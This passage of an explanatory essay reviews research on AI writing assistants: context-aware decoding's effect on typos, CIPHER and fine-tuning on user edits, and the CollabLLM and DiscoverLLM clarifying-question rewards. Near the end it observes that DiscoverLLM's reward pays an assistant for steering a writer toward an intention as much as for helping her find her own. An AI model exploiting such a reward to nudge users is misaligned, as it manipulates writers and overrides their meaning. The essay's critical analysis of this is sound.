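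The adjustment sometimes lowered accuracy. On ordinary questions about a document with unaltered facts, FLAN-T5 11B's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 82.5%. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) aims to prevent such losses in neutral cases.

Typos pose a bigger problem for an editor, because a typo is also improbable without the draft and much more probable with it. If the model's probabilities with the draft follow the noisy-channel rule, the formula becomes:

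score ∝ P(word) × P(draft | word)^(1+α)

The method therefore leaves the prior unchanged but treats the typed letters as stronger evidence than they are. In the earlier example, "a letter form my brother", the odds were about 100 to 1 in favour of correcting "form" to "from". They fall to about 5 to 1 with α at 0.5, and with α at 1, which Shi and colleagues used for the proverbs, they reverse to about 5 to 1 in favour of keeping the typo.

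An assistant could correct the clearest slips first and then apply the method to the corrected draft. It would still need a good way to recognize slips. It would also have to run the model both with and without the draft, and a phone keyboard has little computing power to spare for the extra computation.

### Learning from a writer's edits

When a writer changes what an assistant has written, the edit is evidence of what she wanted. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduces CIPHER, a method that uses this evidence without retraining the model. After each substantial edit, a language model writes a short description of a preference that would explain the edit, such as "bullet points" or "informal tone". CIPHER stores the description with a record of the document. For a new task, it finds the most similar past documents,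 combines their descriptions and adds the result to the model's instructions.

The researchers tested CIPHER over 200 rounds with GPT-4 playing a user who wanted different styles for different kinds of document. The table shows how many tokens the simulated user had to change in total, using the better results for CIPHER.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
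| One general description, updated throughout | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |

For summaries, using one general description of a user's preferences was worse than learning nothing about them. Someone who wants bullet points in her notes on an encyclopedia article doesn't want them in a story for children. The same would apply to a writer who uses strange images in poems and plain words in tax letters.

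*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) studies how to retrain a model on such edits. An edit can serve as evidence that the user prefers the new version, as an example of a good answer, or as a measure of how much work the old answer caused. The paper proves that learning from each kind of feedback has different trade-offs. A method that combined all three did best on two tasks adapted from the earlier study.

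These experiments mostly concern how a user likes things written. An edit reveals a lost meaning only if the writer notices the loss. If the user changes little or nothing, CIPHER treats that as approval and stores the description it has just used as the right one. A writer who lets "palpable" stand because she has forgotten "punctual" would confirm a preference for conventional wording, and the next suggestion could be even more conventional.

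A profile can also become a new prior, as with Smart Compose's personal settings. Suppose a writer has described grief as "palpable" in dozens of emails, and a personalized model gives "palpable" a prior of 0.2 and "punctual" a prior of 0.000001. If she types "punctual", the odds in favour of keeping it fall from the earlier 490 to 1 to about 5 to 1. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that preferences can change, but they kept their simulated user's preferences fixed.

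Learning which slips a writer tends to make would be safer than learning what she tends to say. If the assistant knows that she often types "form" for "from", it can better estimate the chance of a slip without treating any idea as less likely. If she restores "punctual" after a correction, the assistant could remember that too. The writer can also read and change CIPHER's descriptions. She could delete "prefers conventional phrasing" before starting a poem, but she couldn't find that preference among a retrained model's billions of parameters.

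### Rewarding the whole conversation

Training an assistant to make each reply look good discourages it from asking questions, because a finished paragraph usually looks more helpful. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) rewarded replies for their effect on the later conversation. For each possible reply, the software simulated the next few turns, with another language model playing the user, and scored the conversation on how well it achieved the user's goal, how engaging it was and how little text the user had to read and write. A question that didn't immediately improve the document could still score well if the user's answer led to a better one.

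In the writing task, the simulated user had a particular published article in mind, and part of the reward measured how closely the final document matched it. This suits unusual intentions better than asking raters which document they like, because the reward depends on reaching one person's goal. But the articles weren't chosen for unusual ideas, and a document could match most of an article's words while missing its one unusual claim.

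In a study with 201 people, the trained version of Llama 3.1 8B raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. Some participants liked being asked about things they hadn't considered, while others complained of having to repeat information.

The researchers also tested whether the model asked at the right times, using a separate set of questions that people had labelled as ambiguous or clear.

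| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 27.7% |

Whether this is an improvement depends on how many requests are ambiguous. If 50 in 1,000 were, CollabLLM would ask about 26 of them and GPT-4o about eight. But CollabLLM would also ask about 263 of the 950 clear requests, compared with 42 for GPT-4o. A writer who got ten needless questions for every useful one would probably turn the questions off.

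Questions also fail when a writer doesn't yet know the answer. In *DiscoverLLM* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues simulated users whose intentions were still forming. They took existing texts and listed the features of each from vague to specific, such as from "an animal" to "a pet" to "a cat". The simulated user began with only the vague features as intentions and couldn't name a more specific one until the assistant had asked about it or shown something related. The assistant earned a point for each intention the user discovered and lost points for long replies.

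After this training, Llama 3.1 8B helped simulated users discover 42.4% of the intentions counted in creative writing, up from 38.2% before it. CollabLLM, which asked many questions that the users couldn't answer, reached 37.3%. In a study with 75 people, 84% rated their interaction with a trained version of Qwen3-8B at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model. Some participants found the options "a bit standardised", and one complained that the model removed an entire idea when asked to adjust it.

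The assistant gets this reward whether it helps the user discover an intention or steers her toward one. Kim and colleagues assume that the assistant only brings out preferences the user was already disposed to have, so they count every intention she adopts as a success. The design also favours specific options, which are more likely than open questions to sway a writer.

A developer could build simulated users from real writers' notes on their intentions, including intentions to which the model assigns low probability, and reward the assistant only if the final text expresses the intention in the note. The developer would also need to check the simulated users, because a language model playing the writer of "the grief was punctual" might accept a change to "palpable" more readily than she would, and the assistant would then learn to suggest it.
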